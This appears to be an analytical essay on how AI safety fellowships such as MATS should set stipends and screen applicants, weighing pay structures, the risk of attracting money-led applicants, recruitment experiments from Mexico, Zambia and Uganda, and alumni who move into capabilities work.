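Means-tested support, which depends on a fellow's income, savings or dependants, would save only part of the money spent on fellows who would have come unpaid, because a program can check someone's savings but not whether they would work for free. A well-off engineer may refuse an unpaid place, while a graduate with little money may accept one and go into debt. The program would also have to assess bank statements and family circumstances from many countries. Means-testing would penalize people who had saved up for the move, and some applicants would be embarrassed to ask for support. The worst problem is the delay while the program assesses applicants, who can't safely resign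 from their jobs until they know what they will be paid.

A flat stipend with a top-up for dependants avoids most of this. In a three-month program with 100 fellows, an extra $2,000 a month costs $60,000 if it goes only to the ten who are parents, and $600,000 if it goes to everyone. It is also much easier to check whether fellows have a child than how much they have saved. The program can publish the amount in advance and let fellows who don't need the stipend decline it.

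Pay scaled to past salary does the opposite of means-testing, because most of the money goes to people who should already have savings. At half of their old salary for 12 weeks, an engineer who earned $350,000 would get about $40,400 and a postdoc who earned $65,000 would get $7,500. The higher pay is only worth it for someone who wouldn't come otherwise and who is better than the extra fellow the money could have funded. It fits better in a separate senior program, so that the ordinary fellowship can keep a single published rate.

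Another option is to pay only the people whose move goes badly. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested this for people starting projects to grow the field, with $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. The maximum is $300,000 per person, but if one in ten claimed $5,000 a month for six months, the average cost would be $3,000 per person. A much shorter version would give two months' stipend to fellows who leave without a job. The program would still have to define a "decent job" carefully, because people would be paid to keep looking if the money were too easy to claim, and no one would feel secure enough to resign if it were too hard.

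## Selecting fellows when pay attracts applicants

A higher stipend attracts people who care about AI risk but couldn't afford to join before. It also attracts people who have little interest in AI risk and wouldn't apply without the pay. Programs can't reliably tell the two groups apart, so some of the second group will get in. They displace committed candidates if places are limited, and may then take their training and contacts into work that only makes AI more capable, which a safety funder would consider worse than wasting the money.

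### Where the worry comes from

The best-known version of this worry is about grants. In 2022 the effective altruism movement, which funds much of AI safety, suddenly had much more money. A forum user called CitizenTen wrote "The Vultures Are Circling", warning that people were pretending to care about causes to get grants. CitizenTen admitted that the evidence was hearsay and thought committed applicants still far outnumbered the others.

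Part of the new money came from the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, and the discussion faded when FTX collapsed later that year. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* revived it in late 2025, because Anthropic staff were expected to start giving away large sums. *Maybe this will sound impolite* (2026) asks whether it is wise to publicize $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropic money. Its author would accept recruits who treat the work as "just another job", but worries about scammers.

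Fellowships are a poor target for scammers. One of CitizenTen's examples was an unconditional $50,000 scholarship, while a MATS fellow has to do three months of supervised research for less than half as much. The more realistic concern is that fellowships will attract capable people who want a job at an AI company and don't much mind what the job is.

In 2023 MATS said it tried to keep such people out by advertising mainly through AI safety channels, expecting applicants to know the material of an introductory safety course, and asking them difficult questions about the subject. It also saw its pay as a deterrent, since the median fellow could earn significantly more in an industry internship. Press coverage that leads with Anthropic's $3,850 a week undercuts this approach because it reaches people who have never heard of AI safety.

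### A worked example

Suppose a fellowship attracts 800 committed applicants and 200 who mainly want the money when pay is low, and 1,000 of each when pay is high. Suppose also that screening passes 10% of the committed applicants and 2% of the others.

| | Low pay | High pay, 84 places | High pay, places for all who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants who pass | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Money-led applicants who pass | 4 | 20 | 20 |
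| Committed fellows | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Money-led fellows | 4 | 14 | 20 |

If the 84 places are filled in proportion to who passes, higher pay reduces the number of committed fellows from 80 to 70. The number of committed applicants has grown by 25%, so higher pay would increase the number of committed fellows only if the money-led group grew by less than that or screening improved. To get back to 80, the program would have to cut the pass rate for money-led applicants from 2% to 0.5% without lowering the pass rate for committed ones.

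If the program can add places, it has to pay for 36 more fellows to gain 20 committed ones. At MATS's $40,800 per extra fellow, each extra committed fellow costs about $73,000, before counting the higher stipend.

Most importantly, the example ignores differences in ability. Higher pay may attract better researchers as well as more of them, and 70 strong fellows could easily achieve more than 80 weaker ones. If money-led fellows contribute nothing, the committed ones need to be 14% better on average to make up for the lost places. If money-led fellows contribute half as much as committed ones, 7% is enough. The example also ignores any harm that money-led fellows do later, and it assumes that programs choose at random among applicants who pass, although programs try to pick the best.

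All the numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real mix of applicants at any of these programs.

### Whether low pay is a good filter

Good engineers can usually earn more than MATS's stipend, which works out to about $83,000 a year, so those who only want money have little reason to apply. This argument is weaker for PhD students, because MATS said in 2023 that it paid substantially more than comparable academic positions. It is weaker still for Anthropic's fellowship, whose stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

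For many applicants motivated by money, though, the stipend is probably only a small part of the attraction. Many Anthropic fellows later join the company, and a job there is worth far more than the stipend. Someone with savings who wanted that job would do the fellowship unpaid. Cutting the stipend would therefore keep out few of the people who are most likely to end up in capabilities work.

Using low pay to test applicants' motives would keep out people without savings, however committed they are, and still admit careerists with rich parents. Wanting to cover the rent isn't a bad motive. Most of the MATS alumni surveyed wouldn't have come unpaid, and it would be absurd to say they were all motivated mainly by money.

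Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people willing to do a fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have entered the field without it. A program that uses low pay to find committed people will therefore partly select the people it helps least.

A forum post about salaries at effective altruist organizations made the opposite case, arguing that moderate pay attracts a more altruistic pool and that recruiters can't easily tell someone who is 7/10 altruistic from someone who is 8/10. It added that high pay might even put off committed people, who would expect the job to attract good candidates without them. The post defined high pay as at least $150,000 a year or at least 120% of the market rate, so its argument applies much more to Anthropic's stipend than to MATS's.

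One commenter replied that people often have commitment without being willing to accept low pay, or the reverse. In a study of the general public, willingness to give to others correlated at only about 0.24 with willingness to choose the most effective way of helping. Another commenter considered 0.24 fairly large for personality research and doubted that the questionnaires could settle the matter. A third thought that accepting a pay cut might become a more useful signal of commitment as it gets easier to learn what a committed person is supposed to say. That seems to be the best argument for modest pay, but the signal only works among people who can afford the cut.

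### Experiments on pay and motivation

No AI safety fellowship appears to have randomly varied its pay to test how pay affects who applies. Economists have run similar experiments in recruitment for public service jobs, with mixed results.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government program hiring about 350 community development agents. The program advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others, chosen at random. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and higher previous earnings. These applicants also showed at least as much interest in public service on a questionnaire as those who applied at the lower wage.

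*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compares recruitment posters for a new community health job across 48 districts in Zambia. Some districts got posters that stressed career prospects, and the others got posters that stressed service to the community. The job and the pay were the same. The career posters attracted less altruistic applicants on average, but the difference came from weaker candidates, whom the selection panels mostly turned down. The people hired through the career posters were more able and just as altruistic. They made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition fell by 25% relative to the districts with service posters.

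*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from Uganda. A charity was recruiting health promoters, a new role in which earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully advertise a low, middle or high figure in different villages. Higher figures attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies. But people assumed that the better-paid job did less for the community, and the most altruistic people, who tended to stay longer and perform better, were less likely to apply.

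One likely reason for the different results is how much applicants already knew about the job. In Uganda the role was new, so people used the pay to guess what the work was like. Another is how much choice the recruiters had. The Zambian panels could reject weaker applicants, while in Uganda some vacancies went unfilled at low pay. The studies also measured motives differently. The Mexican applicants answered questions about their motives while applying for a job, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, whereas Deserranno measured altruism partly by how much people gave to a health charity.

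MATS is closer to the Zambian case in that it can turn away most applicants and mainly attracts them with a career. But a fellow who doesn't care about the goal is harder to spot, because it may take years to find out whether safety research was useful, whereas a supervisor can count home visits. General altruism also isn't quite the right motive to select for, since many kind people aren't worried about AI. And a stipend of $3,850 a week could have the same effect as in Uganda, by making a safety fellowship look like an ordinary job at an AI company.

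A fellowship could cheaply run its own test of how advertising the stipend affects who applies. It could mention the stipend prominently in a random half of its recruitment emails and leave it out of the other half, whose recipients would see it on the application page. Everyone would get the same pay, and the program could compare the two groups of applicants.

### How programs screen

MATS has published far more than other programs about how it selects fellows. For Summer 2026, it asked applicants to rank AI risks by importance and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference ranking. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score got onto a mentor's list, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The number of types of AI safety activity applicants had done, such as courses or research programs, predicted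 who got listed only slightly better than chance.

This shows who gets selected, but not who cares about AI safety. An applicant can learn the expected order in an evening, while someone with good reasons to disagree with it loses points. MATS suggests replacing the activity list with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. That would be harder to fake, but it favors people who have had time to do unpaid work.

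Applicants also explained their top three risks in writing. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged 22% of these explanations as AI-written. Mentors listed 5.1% of the flagged applicants and 9.7% of the others. The tool makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to tidy up their English, so automatically rejecting flagged applicants would be unfair to non-native speakers. But applicants who mainly want the money can now use AI to write a statement of motive with almost no effort.

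Work tests measure ability, but some applicants cheat on them. In one test, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* labels 24 of them as having cheated with AI. Those 24 scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 of those in the top grade, and mentors still listed three of the 24. MATS (2026) also found over three cohorts that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. This is partly to be expected, because people who do badly on the test rarely become fellows.

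References are harder to fake because somebody has to vouch for the applicant, but a physicist changing careers may not know anyone in AI safety. Although a reference from an AI safety organization helps, the counts in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* imply that 74% of the people mentors listed didn't have one, so newcomers without one still have a chance.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared 32 fellows in an earlier cohort who had these references with 54 who didn't. Mentors rated those with the references 7.65 out of 10 on average, and those without 7.31. Once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, having such a reference did not improve the prediction of mentors' ratings. The samples are small, but the results give little reason to require such a reference.

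A live discussion of research is probably the best way to find out whether someone has thought about AI risk, because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. But spending half an hour with each of the roughly 600 applicants who reach MATS's last stage would take about 300 hours. This format also favors people who know the field's vocabulary. Sending everyone the same short paper beforehand and asking what is wrong with it would give newcomers a better chance.

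These methods predict performance poorly even when combined. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

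### How much commitment to ask for

The most useful figures on motive come from Winter 2023-24, when MATS asked mentors to rate how committed their fellows were to reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, but 15% of fellows, or about nine of the 63, got 5 or less. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated but liable to switch if it became too inconvenient. These fellows weren't necessarily motivated by money, and MATS had cut its stipend for this cohort, so modest pay doesn't keep out everyone with weak commitment. Of the fellows rated 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of the rest. Those mentors may have been stricter, or they may have attracted more people who wanted a job at their company.

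Some critics think MATS should select fellows much more strictly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has said that half of the fellows finish the program unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. A fellow who attended two cohorts thought this was somewhat true, though most participants in the later cohort were very concerned about the risk. The fellow suggested giving applicants a test, without internet access, on basic arguments about AI risk.

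Others replied that people can do useful safety work, such as building research tools, out of curiosity or pride in the work. The counterargument was that the same motives lead just as easily to a capabilities job, and that a training program can't control what its fellows do afterwards. This seems right for a program that hopes to start careers, but less so for a mentor who just needs a good engineer for three months. So mentors have some reason to care less about motive than the funder does.

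Being too cautious also has a downside. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* notes that after an influential 2022 memo warned against growing the safety field too quickly, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about diluting their quality.

Programs can continue assessing fellows after admitting them. MATS has required fellows to name the threat they are working on in their research plans and explain how the project would help. By the time a mentor decides whether to endorse an extension, they have worked with the fellow for weeks, which gives them much better evidence than an application form. A fellow who came mainly for the money may still get the initial stipend, but the program can refuse to fund an extension.

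### How many fellows go into capabilities work

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working on AI capabilities. Two more alumni gave the same answer too late for MATS to count them. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third worked at an incubator on startups meant to improve AI safety. The true share may be higher, because alumni who had left the field had less reason to respond.

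Other estimates are higher. A quick estimate based on the LinkedIn analysis of nine fellowships put the share working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams at about 4.5%, or around 30 people. MATS has since said in a forum comment that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. If 80% work in safety, as Kidd reported, about 10% work on capabilities, which is seven times the survey figure and probably more accurate.

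The 2025 MATS survey reports that between 50% and 100% of respondents in each cohort had worked at a "frontier lab", but it doesn't help much because it doesn't separate safety from capabilities roles. The line between them is also disputed, and Kidd's interview with Cognitive Revolution covers whether anyone can draw it clearly.

Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. In 2023 MATS estimated that an additional typical fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because safety is more neglected and most capabilities work achieves little. That estimate doesn't cover a former fellow on a leading company's pretraining team, who isn't a typical capabilities researcher.

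A more cautious calculation gives the program credit for only some of the safety careers. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 80 go into safety, 30 of them because of the program, and 10 go into capabilities, all because of the program. The fellowship still does more good than harm unless each capabilities researcher does at least three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The real threshold is probably higher, since most MATS fellows already have a technical background and MATS thinks they would have worked in AI anyway.

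None of these figures show whether higher stipends make the problem worse. To find out, a program would need to ask fellows at the start whether they would have joined for a lower stipend, and keep their answers from mentors. A few years later, it would need to check whether those who said no were more likely than the others to be working on capabilities.
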